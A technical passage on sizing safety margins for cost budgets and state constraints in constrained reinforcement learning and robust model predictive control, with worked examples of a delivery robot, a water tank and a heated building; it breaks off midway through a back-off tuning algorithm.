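Write u(π) = C(π) − Ĉ(π) for the cost underestimate, now allowed to be negative, and let π̂ be the policy that training returns. Then

C(π̂) − d = u(π̂) − (d − Ĉ(π̂)).

This only rearranges the definition of u, so it holds for every algorithm and every kind of error. The term in brackets is the policy's apparent slack. If the apparent slack is zero, the violation equals the underestimate. If training stops at a tightened limit, the apparent slack is m, and the violation is u(π̂) − m when that is positive.

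Suppose the delivery robot's operator believes that the fast route costs 40, when it costs 50. The optimiser works with Ĉ = 10 + 30p, sets this equal to 25, and gets p = 0.5. The true cost is 10 + 40 × 0.5 = 30, which is 5 over the limit. The estimate for this policy is also 5 too low, because it misses 10 on every fast trip and half the trips are fast. The reward is 8, compared with 7.5 for the best policy within the limit, so the operator would see nothing worrying in the reward.

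Slack absorbs some or all of the error. With a limit of 60, the robot always takes the fast route at an estimated cost of 40, and the apparent slack of 20 covers the underestimate of 10. With a limit of 45, the apparent slack is only 5, so the robot ends up 5 over. The constraint is then slack under the estimated cost, although it binds under the true cost.

An overestimate leaves part of the budget unused. If the operator believes that the fast route has a cost of 60, the robot takes it on 30% of trips and averages a cost of 22 and a reward of 7.2. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls underestimates optimistic errors and overestimates pessimistic errors. It studies optimisers that use a learned model in place of a constraint that nobody can write as a formula, such as the minimum pressure in a water network. In that setting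 too, only optimistic errors make an accepted decision break the true constraint.

### The error that matters is the one at the final policy

The robot exceeded the limit by 5, but a margin of 5 is larger than it needs. With the limit tightened to 20, the robot takes the fast route on a third of its trips and its true cost is 23.3, which is 1.7 below the original limit. A margin of 3.75 corrects the error exactly. It gives a tightened limit of 21.25, and solving 10 + 30p = 21.25 gives p = 0.375, where the true cost is 25. A margin smaller than 5 is enough because tightening the limit also reduces the number of fast trips, and with it the underestimate.

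The correction can also fall short. Suppose instead that the operator has the fast route's cost right but believes the slow route costs 5 when it costs 10. The optimiser solves 5 + 45p = 25 and gets p = 0.444, for a true cost of 27.8. Subtracting the observed violation of 2.8 gives a limit of 22.2, but the robot still spends 25.3. The tighter limit sends more trips along the slow route, so the underestimate grows with the margin. A margin of 3.125 would bring the true cost to exactly 25.

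In general, the smallest sufficient margin satisfies m = u(π_m), where π_m is the policy that training returns when the limit is d − m, and u(π_m) is the amount by which its cost is underestimated. A designer who measures the violation once and subtracts it from the limit is using the old policy's error, so they should measure again after retraining. Without retraining, a margin is safe if it is at least as large as the largest underestimate among policies whose estimated cost is at most d − m.

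### How large each kind of error is

Sampling noise is the easiest error to estimate. The average cost over n independent episodes has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of a single episode's cost divided by √n. For the robot that tosses a coin, the standard deviation is 20, so the standard error over 100 trips is 2. For one policy fixed in advance, the true cost exceeds the estimate by more than 1.64 standard errors, here 3.3, about 5% of the time.

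A bias in the cost signal is often much larger, because it adds up over the episode. Suppose a sensor misses an average of one unsafe step in every fifty steps the robot takes. The signal then undercounts the cost by 0.02 per step, or 20 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A robot trained to a limit of 25 would have a true cost of 45. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the error and a comparable limit by the same factor.

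Errors in a simulator or a learned model can grow even faster. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* that a model which predicts one step at a time builds each prediction on the last, so its errors compound over long horizons. Suppose the real robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step of getting stuck in a hazard, after which every step costs 1, and the simulator leaves this out. Over 1,000 steps, the robot gets stuck in about 1% of episodes, with 500 steps left on average, so the simulator underestimates the average cost per episode by about 5.

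| Source of error | Error in total cost | With four times as many episodes | With episodes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise: 100 episodes, standard deviation 20 | about 2 | about 1 | about 2.8, if steps vary independently |
| Cost signal misses 0.02 per step for 1,000 steps | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Simulator omits a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of getting stuck | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Running more episodes reduces only the noise. If the designer doubles both the cost limit and the episode length, the sensor's bias takes up the same share of the limit as before, but the simulator's error takes up twice the share.

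Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues attribute their cost critics' underestimates to an old result, that the minimum of several noisy estimates is biased low. When the multiplier is positive, training steers the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only because the noise was negative. If two actions have the same true cost and the critic's estimates have independent, zero-mean normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average 0.56σ below the true cost.

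The critic also learns from its own estimates of later states, so the bias passes back to earlier steps. If every step adds the same bias, the total reaches 0.56σ × γ / (1 − γ), or about 56σ for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.05 in each estimate could then produce an underestimate of 2.8, more than the whole discounted budget of 2.5. This is close to a worst case, since real policies don't always choose between equally costly actions, and nearby estimates tend to share their errors. But it explains how a critic that looks accurate on single actions can be very wrong about total cost.

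Old data make this worse. Wu and colleagues attribute larger errors to training critics on episodes from earlier policies, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same underestimation when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Li and Kooij add that early in training a critic may have seen too little data to estimate costs reliably. An underestimate measured at the end of a run may therefore be a poor guide to violations earlier in the run.

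To combine the sources of error, a designer should add the biases and treat independent noise separately. If the simulator underestimates the cost by 5 and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 2, a margin of 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 covers both about 95% of the time for one fixed policy. Most of that margin accounts for the simulator's error, so running more episodes would be a poor use of effort.

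### Why unbiased estimates still fail

All these figures are for a policy that was fixed before anyone saw the estimates. An optimiser chooses among many policies by their estimates, and that alone creates an error in the unsafe direction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decisions in general. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the selection favours options whose values were overestimated.

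With three equally good options and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) fixed an error in their simulation and raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart.

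Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the argument to budgets. They choose among strategies such as maintenance schedules or courses of treatment, each with an estimated average cost. A rule that admits only strategies with estimates inside the budget tends to admit those whose estimates are too low by chance.

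If ten candidate policies for the robot all have a true cost of 26 against the limit of 25, and each has an unbiased cost estimate with a standard deviation of 2, a single candidate has a 0.31 probability of looking feasible, because its estimate must be at least 1 too low. The probability that at least one of the ten looks feasible is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or 0.975, so the optimiser is almost certain to find a policy that passes the check but breaks the limit. The policies that pass have estimates 2.3 too low on average, although the estimates of all ten are unbiased.

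With a margin of 3, a candidate passes only if its estimate is 22 or less. This has probability 0.023, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes falls to about 0.21. For that chance to be 5%, the margin would have to be 2.3 for one candidate, 4.1 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred, so the required margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. Kim and Jang find the same in their guarantees, where the effect of adding candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number.

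The example with ten candidates is simplified, because a real optimiser also maximises reward. Higher-cost policies usually earn more reward, so among the policies that pass the check, the optimiser tends to pick those most likely to be over the limit. Suppose the robot's candidates have true costs of 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30, others cost less, and the optimiser picks the highest-cost candidate that passes. With the same independent noise, its choice is over the limit 47% of the time, even though a policy with a true cost of exactly 25 is available.

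Assuming independent noise overstates the problem in one respect, because similar policies tend to share their errors. A thousand nearly identical policies behave more like a handful of independent candidates. It is hard to say how many independent candidates a neural network's training run amounts to, so a designer who needs an exact figure for the overshoot would do better to measure the final policy's cost on episodes not used in training.

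*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) studies constraints on an expected value that must be estimated from a sample. A decision that barely satisfies the constraint on the sample may well violate the true constraint. Lam adds a margin to the sample average so that, with a chosen probability, the true average is no higher than this sum for all decisions at once. Because the bound covers all decisions, it also holds for a policy selected using the same sample, which a confidence interval computed for one policy doesn't guarantee.

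Lam also argues against using the same margin for every decision, since this penalises decisions whose cost varies little. A robot that always takes the slow route costs exactly 10 per trip and needs no allowance for noise, whereas one that picks its route by coin toss needs the largest allowance. Scaling the margin to each policy's standard error avoids this, and methods that set confidence bounds during learning build on the idea.

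Selection also moves the optimiser to places where the cost model has had little testing. Suppose that 95% of the robot's logged trips took the slow route, and that the cost model is correct for the slow route but underestimates the cost of the fast route by 10. The average error on the logged trips is 0.5. If the optimiser then raises the share of fast trips to half, the average error rises to 5. An operator who checked the model thoroughly against the logs could therefore still underestimate the average error by a factor of ten.

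Thind and colleagues measured this effect on three simulated engineering problems: a chemical reactor, a processing plant and a water network. They added a margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random inputs, and then let an optimiser choose the cheapest design that satisfied the padded constraint. The share of chosen designs that broke the true constraint hardly changed:

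| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams-Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In a further study on the reactor and the plant, Thind and colleagues found that the margin covered at least 89% of random inputs in every run, but as few as 17% of the designs the optimiser chose. Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the failures by itself, because the margin covered random inputs that were just as close better in almost every run. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser back into the interior, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

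These are one-off design choices, whereas a reinforcement learning agent that collects new data has at least one advantage: it keeps testing its estimates in the states it now visits. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't have that advantage, so the experiments seem a fair warning for it. Held-out data used to size a margin should come from the policies that the optimiser returns.

### A limit on the average is not a limit on each episode

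Even with a perfect cost estimate, the robot's best policy exceeds the limit on every fast trip, and 37.5% of its trips are fast. A margin sized to cover estimation errors therefore doesn't address these violations.

A margin on the average cost reduces the number of high-cost trips, but slowly. With a margin of 3, the robot still takes the fast route on 30% of trips. For at most 5% of trips to exceed 25, the average cost would have to fall to 12, a margin of 13, and the reward would fall from 7.5 to 6.2. If even one overrun is unacceptable, the robot must always go slowly. Lin and colleagues impose this stricter requirement on their agents by applying the budget to every trajectory.

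A margin of 3 barely affects single trips, but it protects a monthly budget well. Suppose the operator reviews the average cost of each month's 100 trips. At the exact optimum, that average exceeds 25 in about half of all months. With a margin of 3, it does so in about 5%. The designer therefore needs to know whether the limit applies to single trips or to monthly averages.

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* remarks that constraints satisfied in expectation are, "very loosely speaking", violated 50% of the time. This is about right for the monthly average, since averages of many similar trips spread almost symmetrically around their mean. It can be far off for single episodes, because policies with the same average cost can exceed the limit at very different rates. The robot exceeds its limit on 37.5% of trips. A robot that incurs no cost on 99%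 of trips and a cost of 2,500 on the rest also averages 25, but exceeds the limit on only 1% of trips. One that incurs no cost on 1% of trips and about 25.25 on the others exceeds it on 99%.

The remark can also understate the risk. The chemical processes in that paper have limits that must hold at every time step of a run. If each of ten independent steps had a 50% chance of breaking its limit, 99.9% of runs would contain at least one violation.

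Knowing the average cost of every step doesn't tell you how often the total will exceed the budget either, as Kim and Jang show with a two-step example. Each step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average total is 1, and the budget is 1.5. If the two costs are independent, the total exceeds the budget a quarter of the time. If the second cost always equals the first, the total exceeds it half the time. The gap widens with more steps. Over ten steps with a budget of 9.5, independent costs exceed the budget about once in a thousand runs, while linked costs still exceed it half the time. Several of the strategies Kim and Jang tested had an average cost inside the budget but exceeded it more than a fifth of the time.

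A normal distribution fitted to the mean and standard deviation of episode cost gives a very poor estimate of the share of episodes over the limit when high-cost episodes are rare. If the robot takes the fast route on 1% of trips, its average cost is 10.4 and its standard deviation is about 4, so the limit lies 3.7 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would put about 0.012% of trips over the limit, but the true share is 1%, about 80 times larger.

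Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, found larger errors in trained agents. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run on a limited battery budget and a point robot to reach goals past hazards, while keeping the probability of an over-limit episode below 2%. The typical trained policy had an average cost 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in the running task and 5.0 in the navigation task. Episodes exceeded the limit more often than a normal distribution predicts, by a factor of about two million in the running task and thirty thousand in the navigation task.

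Their method uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees that at most a share ε of episodes exceed the limit if the average cost is at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations below the limit. For ε = 5%, that is 4.4 standard deviations. With this margin, the robot could take the fast route on only 0.7% of trips, although 5% would meet the requirement. Methods that simulate the policy, count the episodes over the limit and constrain their share directly avoid most of this excess caution.

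A limit on each episode's total cost still ignores how the costs are spread within the episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. One spends eight steps in a row inside a forbidden zone, and the other never spends more than three. They argue that the long stay is more harmful than a few brief ones. If that is true of the hazard, the designer should make the cost rise with each consecutive unsafe step, because a larger margin would affect both paths alike.

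## Size the margin from a known bound on the error

If a designer knows the largest error that one step can add, they can calculate a sufficient margin before running the policy. Control engineers worked out how to do this for model predictive control (MPC), which plans a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon, but carries out only the first action before measuring the state and planning again. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) notes that MPC can guarantee that a system stays within its limits, but only relative to a particular model. Robust MPC extends the guarantee to real systems that differ from the model by a bounded amount.

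These limits apply to quantities such as a level, speed or temperature, and they must hold at every step. A cost budget instead limits the average total cost, so only part of the method applies to it.

### The calculation for a water tank

Take a tank whose level x must not exceed 10. At each step a pump adds or removes an amount a, and rain and leaks change the level by a further amount w:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ + wₜ

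The first step is to bound the disturbance. Suppose that w always lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The second step is to work out how far the real level can drift from the plan. The planner's model leaves out w and predicts a level z, so the deviation is e = x − z. If the pump sticks to its planned schedule, every disturbance stays in the tank and the deviation can grow by 0.5 a step. After 20 steps it could be 10, as large as the limit itself. Now let the pump also remove half of the current deviation at each step, so that

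eₜ₊₁ = 0.5 eₜ + wₜ.

The largest possible deviation is then 0.5 after one step, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three, and it never exceeds 1. In general, if a share ρ of the deviation remains after each step and the disturbance is at most w̄, the largest deviation after k steps is w̄(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

The third step is to subtract this deviation from the limit, separately for each step of the plan. The last column below shows how high the level could go if the planner used these margins but the disturbance could actually reach 0.6.

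| Steps ahead | Margin without feedback | Margin with feedback | Tightened limit with feedback | Highest level if the disturbance reaches 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 9.25 | 10.15 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 9.125 | 10.175 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.999 | 9.001 | 10.2 |

The pump needs a margin too. It removes half of the deviation, which can approach 1, so the plan has to leave up to 0.5 of the pump's capacity free for corrections.

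The fourth step constrains where the plan ends, because a vehicle's plan can respect every limit and still finish one metre from a wall at full speed. Robust MPC requires the plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which a simple fixed rule keeps the system within its limits forever, whatever the disturbances. For the tank, the rule could be to move the level halfway to a target of 9. From a level of 10, the next level is at most 9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 10, so the rule works from any level up to 10. The real level can be above the planned one when the plan ends, so the terminal set also needs a margin.

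### Why the margins grow along the plan

With a strong enough pump, a margin of 0.5 at every step would keep the tank below 10, because the controller measures the level and plans again before the next disturbance arrives. The growing margins ensure that the controller can always find a new plan without a stronger pump.

Suppose the plan runs along the tightened limits of 9.5, 9.25 and 9.125, and the first disturbance is as bad as possible, so the level reaches 10 instead of 9.5. The pump removes half of the deviation at each step, so the next two levels in the old plan become 9.25 + 0.25 = 9.5 and 9.125 + 0.125 = 9.25. These equal the tightened limits for one and two steps ahead, so the corrected plan is still allowed. Each increase in the margin covers the part of the latest disturbance that will still be in the tank at that step. With a flat margin of 0.5, a plan that runs along the limit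 of 9.5 would be corrected to 9.75, and the controller would have to find a different plan, which might not exist if the pump is weak.

The corrected plan is one step shorter than the horizon, and the terminal set's fixed rule supplies the missing step. So if the controller finds a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Once upon a time step* (2023) gives the conditions under which a controller that always has a plan also stays within its limits.

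Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, developed margins of this kind for linear systems with any number of state variables. They proved that, if the initial state is feasible, the controller respects the limits under every disturbance within the bound. It also brings the system into the smallest region where it can keep it despite the disturbances. For the tank, that region extends 1 above and below the target.

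### A tube of constant width

*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) keeps the real path inside a tube around the planned one. The tube has the same width at every step, whereas the margins of Chisci and colleagues grow (*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*, 2021). For the tank, the margin would be 1 throughout, and the planned level could never exceed 9. To make up for the wider margin, the plan may start anywhere within the tube's width of the measured level. If the measured level is 9.8, the plan can start at 9.

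Feedback determines how wide the tube is. In the formula above, if the disturbance is at most w̄, the margin is at most w̄/(1 − ρ), which is twice w̄ for ρ = 0.5 and ten times w̄ for ρ = 0.9. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model* (2026) applies the same rule to a two-wheeled self-balancing robot. It uses ρ = 0.815 and a horizon of 20 steps, so the last margin is 5.3 times the first.

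Designers can therefore choose the feedback rule to make the margins small. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) does this by solving an optimisation problem before the controller runs, which also enlarges the set of states from which the controller can start. For the tank, the best rule removes the whole deviation in one step, which gives a margin of 0.5 at every step, but systems with inertia seldom allow such a fast correction.

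*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) gives an example with inertia. It has two state variables, with limits of 1.85 and 2, and a control action of at most 2.4. A disturbance of up to 0.5 acts on each variable. The published coefficients of the optimised feedback give a tube that extends 0.925 in the first variable and 1.0 in the second. The margins use up half of the room between the target and each limit, as well as 0.88 of the control action. With the same feedback, disturbances of up to 1 would leave no room, and the designer would need better feedback, a smaller disturbance or looser limits.

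### When the bound is wrong

If the disturbance can reach 0.6 and the designer assumed 0.5, the real deviation can approach 1.2. A pump that follows one long plan with feedback then exceeds the limit by up to 0.2, as the table shows. Setting the bound too low by δ leads to a violation of up to δ/(1 − ρ), so weak feedback magnifies errors in the bound as well as disturbances. A controller that plans again from the measured level exceeds the limit by at most 0.1, because only one unexpected disturbance can arrive between plans. This holds only if the pump is strong enough to bring the level back down to 9.5 in one step.

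Even a correct bound on the error of a single step may be of little use if the system is nonlinear. In a linear system, the deviation shrinks or grows in the same way from every state, and the result of Mayne and colleagues depends on this. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early nonlinear method that uses a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If that factor is 1.2 and each step adds an error of up to 0.5, the margin after ten steps is 13, which is more than the tank's limit.

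Later methods use feedback that shrinks the distance between the real path and the planned one. *A nonlinear model predictive control framework using reference generic terminal ingredients* (2019) assumes such feedback exists and calculates the margins from its contraction rate, the factor ρ that multiplies the distance at each step. With a rate of 0.8, the margin after ten steps would be 2.2 instead of 13. Other nonlinear methods keep the tube but need their own conditions. *Tube MPC Scheme based on Robust Control Invariant Set* applies a tube to systems with a Lipschitz constant and guarantees that a plan exists at every step if one exists at the start.

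Proving that a system contracts is the difficult part. Xu and colleagues argue that this is hard for a learned model that predicts from a window of past measurements. At each step the model copies most of the window forward unchanged, so errors in those copied values do not shrink under the usual measure of distance.

### Learning the controller while keeping the bound

A designer rarely knows the disturbance bound in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2019) estimate it from data while reinforcement learning improves the controller. Their policy is a robust MPC controller instead of a neural network. Q-learning, which learns how good each action is in the long run, adjusts the parameters of the controller's planning problem. These can include the weights in the objective, the model, the feedback rule and the shape of the set of possible disturbances.

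The data constrain the learning. After each step, the algorithm calculates the difference between the state it measured and the state that the model predicted:

wₖ = sₖ₊₁ − (A sₖ + B aₖ + b)

where A, B and b are the model's coefficients. The set of possible disturbances is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and it must contain every difference observed so far. Learning may change the shape of the region, but not in a way that leaves out an observed point. An update that made the region smaller for the sake of performance would be rejected if it broke this rule.

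Storing every observation would soon become impractical, so the algorithm keeps only the corner points of their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing them. Zanon and Gros prove that this loses nothing, because if the disturbance region contains the corner points, it also contains everything between them. The algorithm solves a small optimisation problem to check whether a new observation lies inside the hull, and can discard it if it does. This saving depends on a fixed model, since changing A or B changes every past difference and the algorithm would have to recalculate them all.

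The margin for each limit then comes from a sum. For limit i, k steps ahead, it is

dᵢ,ₖ = Σⱼ max over w of (C_K)ᵢ (A_K)ʲ w, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

Here A_K describes how a deviation evolves under feedback, and (C_K)ᵢ describes how much that deviation counts towards limit i. Each term is the worst effect of one past disturbance, which a linear program can find. For the tank, A_K is 0.5 and C_K is 1, so the margin three steps ahead is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, as before. The calculation is differentiable, so learning can account for how the region's shape affects the margins and hence the reward. In their partly optimised code, recalculating the margins took about twice as long as planning.

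The region's shape matters because only some disturbances can push the system past a given limit. If the tank's observed disturbances run from −0.5 to 0.3, only the upward ones can push the level over 10, so the final margin is 0.6 instead of 1. With several variables, a region with few sides can't fit the data closely everywhere, so it should fit most closely where the policy operates close to a limit.

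Zanon and Gros tested this in a simulation with two state variables, position and speed, using a four-sided region, while the hull of the observed disturbances had 28 sides. The target position was at first far from the upper limit of 1 and then moved to exactly 1. Once the tightened limit began to restrict the controller, learning reshaped the region on the side that affected the margin. This reduced the final margin by only about 0.019, or about 2% of the limit, but the region still contained all the data. In a second simulation, of an industrial evaporator, the region changed shape in a similar way. The most profitable operating point there lay exactly on the lower limit for the product's concentration, so the margin directly affected profit.

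Exploration, in which the agent tries actions that don't look best, could easily break a limit. During exploration, Zanon and Gros solve the same planning problem with a random term added to its objective, so the controller chooses unusual actions that still leave it with a safe plan.

The proof of safety assumes that future disturbances fall inside the hull of the past ones. Zanon and Gros say that no finite dataset can guarantee this without further assumptions, which they call a fundamental limitation. The probability of any violation is at most the probability that the region misses some possible disturbance, but they don't calculate this bound, which is hard to do in general.

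The assumption will often fail. If the tank's disturbances are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the largest of 2,000 draws is equally likely to be among the first 1,000 or the last 1,000. So after 1,000 steps of data, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 steps will contain a disturbance larger than any so far. The new maximum will be only slightly larger if the distribution has a sharp upper end, as it did in the evaporator simulation, but it may be much larger if large disturbances are possible and rare.

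When an observation falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region immediately. The larger margins may leave the controller without a feasible plan, so it may exceed the tightened limits at a high penalty. According to Zanon and Gros, safety is lost but usually returns quickly. A disturbance outside the region doesn't always cause a violation, because the system may be far from its limits when it happens.

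### Measuring a separate margin for each step of the plan

Xu and colleagues measure the model's prediction error at each step of the plan instead of using a disturbance bound. Their system controls the heating of a simulated four-storey apartment building with eight temperature zones, which must stay between 19 and 24 °C. The controllers plan an hour ahead in four 15-minute steps and try to use electricity when it is cheap.

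To find the margins, they run the learned model forward for four steps on data kept out of training, using the heating settings recorded in the data. At each step they record the largest error among the eight zones. They then sort the errors for that step and take one near the top of the list as the margin. With 999 samples and a target of 99%, the margin would be the 990th smallest error. This method, called split conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does assume that future errors are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions. For a standard MPC controller, the margins were:

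| Minutes ahead | Margin (°C) | Allowed temperatures (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.12 | 20.1 to 22.9 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 20.6 to 22.4 |
| 45 | 2.04 | 21.0 to 22.0 |
| 60 | 2.35 | 21.4 to 21.6 |

The margins grow with each step of the plan, though by a little less each time, much as the tank's do. An hour ahead, they leave only 0.3 °C of the original 5 °C range.

They compared three controllers with and without these margins over one simulated winter week, with settings chosen to push the temperatures towards their limits. One was the MPC controller. The other two were neural networks trained in advance to choose the heating settings, one using a fixed model and the other trained jointly with its model. Violations are measured in degree-hours, so one zone that is 2 °C out of range for half an hour adds 1 degree-hour.

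| Controller | Violations without margins (°C·h) | Violations with margins (°C·h) | Increase in the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 15.3 | 0.09 | 2.9% |
| Neural network, fixed model | 55.4 | 0 | 25.4% |
| Neural network, joint training | 277.1 | 0 | 24.6% |

The margins almost eliminated violations in all three cases. The networks' bills rose a lot partly because they had been low before, when the networks let the rooms go far out of range. With margins, MPC still had a lower bill than either network, but took about 12 seconds per decision, compared with less than a millisecond for the networks.

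Longer plans need larger margins, and a margin above 2.5 °C leaves no allowed temperature. Of the 80 settings Xu and colleagues tried for joint training, 76 left some allowed temperature at every step of a one-hour plan, but only four did for a two-hour plan. The fixed model, which they trained to predict several steps ahead, left some allowed temperature in all 16 settings at both lengths. Giving more weight to accuracy over several steps also helped the jointly trained models. So when the margins become too large to use, a designer can first try training the model to predict over the whole length of the plan.

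The formal guarantee covers only the next 15 minutes, because the controller carries out one step before measuring again. The probability that all the temperatures stay within their limits is at least the probability that the predictions stay within the tightened limits, minus 1%. Xu and colleagues estimated the probability for the predictions on separate data. The median guarantee across settings was 81% for joint training and 0% for the fixed model. One of those fixed-model settings was used in the test week and produced no violations, so a low guarantee here doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe. The calculation counts a predicted room temperature between the tightened limit and the real one as a violation.

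A more serious weakness is that the margins come from recorded heating settings, while the trained network chooses its own. Thind and colleagues measured this selection problem. Xu and colleagues assume it doesn't arise, and their test week gives some support for that assumption. A designer could check by running the trained policy, recording new errors and recalculating the margins.

### What carries over to a cost budget

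A cost budget fits the same framework if we treat the running total as another state variable. If yₜ is the cost so far, then yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + cₜ, and the constraint is that the total at the end of the episode is at most d. If the estimate of each step's cost can be too low by up to ε, the total after T steps can be too low by up to Tε. As in the tank without feedback, ρ = 1 and nothing removes past errors, which is why the faulty sensor's error of 0.02 per step, described earlier, added up to 20 over 1,000 steps. A margin sized for short episodes will be too small for long ones.

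Feedback slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each unit of the tank's level adds 0.01 to the cost at every step. If feedback keeps the real level within 1 of the plan, the cost estimate is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, but that can still add up to 10 over 1,000 steps. Without feedback, the deviation itself would grow, and the error could be hundreds of times larger. Margins for model-based cost estimates should therefore be based on the errors that remain when the policy responds to what happens. Adding up the model's one-step errors as if nothing corrected them would make the margin far too large.

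MPC also benefits from replanning. A standard trained policy doesn't replan, and its actions depend on the current state, which usually doesn't include the cost so far. Suppose the delivery robot has a monthly budget of 2,500 for 100 trips, and its operator again believes that the fast route costs 40 when it costs 50. A fixed policy overspends by 5 per trip on average, or 500 a month. A robot that measures the cost of every trip can instead recalculate its probability of taking the fast route from the remaining budget. Taking the slow route 100 times would cost 1,000, which leaves 1,500 for the extra 40 that each fast trip costs. Once the 1,500 is gone, the robot takes only the slow route, so it overspends by at most 20 for the month. The slow route serves the same purpose as the terminal set, because the robot can always fall back on it without using any of the 1,500.

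This correction works only if the robot can measure its true cost during the month. If a sensor misses some of the cost, the running total is too low, and planning again from it doesn't help. The correction also requires a budget on the actual total, whereas the usual constraint limits an average over many possible episodes.

The largest obstacle is usually finding a useful bound. Rain falls on the tank whatever the pump does, so one disturbance bound applies to every plan. But the error in a cost estimate depends on the policy, and usually nobody can say how large it could be for a policy that training hasn't produced yet. A bound that covers every policy may be very loose. The robot's estimate is 10 too low on each fast trip, so a margin of 10 would cover any policy, but a margin of 3.75 is enough.

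When the designer can bound the error for each action, it is better to add the bound to that action's cost than to take one margin off the budget. Suppose the operator knows that the fast route could cost up to 10 more than the estimate of 40, and is sure that the slow route costs 10. The robot can then train with costs of 50 and 10. It takes the fast route on 37.5% of trips, the best mix within the limit, and no one has to calculate the margin of 3.75. Robust constrained reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to the transition probabilities by optimising against the worst model in a given set. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, point out that the worst model changes as the policy does.

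For most deep reinforcement learning systems, nobody has a reliable bound for individual actions either. If there is a simulator, the designer can instead run the trained policy many times and adjust the margin until the results are acceptable.

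## Tune the margin by simulating the trained policy

A designer with a simulator can find the margin by training a policy, running it many times, adjusting the margin and training again. In the earlier case, the delivery robot's training puts the cost of the fast route at 40 instead of 50. If the simulator has the true cost, the trained robot averages 30 per trip without a margin and 23.3 with a margin of 5. A straight line through these two results crosses the limit of 25 at a margin of 3.75, which is the exact answer because the robot's cost changes linearly with the margin. In most problems the line gives only a better guess, and the designer has to train and simulate again to check it.

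Chemical engineers use this procedure for limits that must hold at every step in, say, 99% of runs, so they have to estimate a probability from their simulations as well as an average.

### Back-off in process design

*Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control* (Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues, 1994) compared control schemes by how much the back-off, or safety margin, costs under each. Early methods sized the back-off for the worst disturbance. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* instead uses a probability, describing the plant's fluctuations as an ellipsoid around the operating point, extending two standard deviations in each direction for 95% confidence. The method moves the centre until the whole ellipsoid fits inside the limits. It chooses the feedback rule at the same time, because the rule determines the ellipsoid's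 shape.

That calculation needs a linear model and normally distributed disturbances. Stochastic predictive control, which plans ahead with a probabilistic model of the plant, can use simulations instead. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) simulates the controller, sets the back-offs from quantiles of the simulated constraint values, and scales them until enough runs stay within the limits.

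### The algorithm step by step

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, by Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), applies the same idea to a neural network policy. Write g for the amount by which a run exceeds a limit, so that g ≤ 0 means that the run respects it. There is one such number for every constraint j and every time step t. A run succeeds if all of them are zero or less, and the designer wants a success probability of at least 1 − α. The algorithm has five steps:

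1. Train a policy with no back-offs.
2. Simulate this policy many times. For each constraint and time step, set the initial back-off to a high quantile of g minus the average of g.
3. Multiply the back-offs for constraint j by a factor γⱼ and train a new policy that has to keep g + γⱼb ≤ 0, where b is the initial back-off. Do this for a few different sets of factors.
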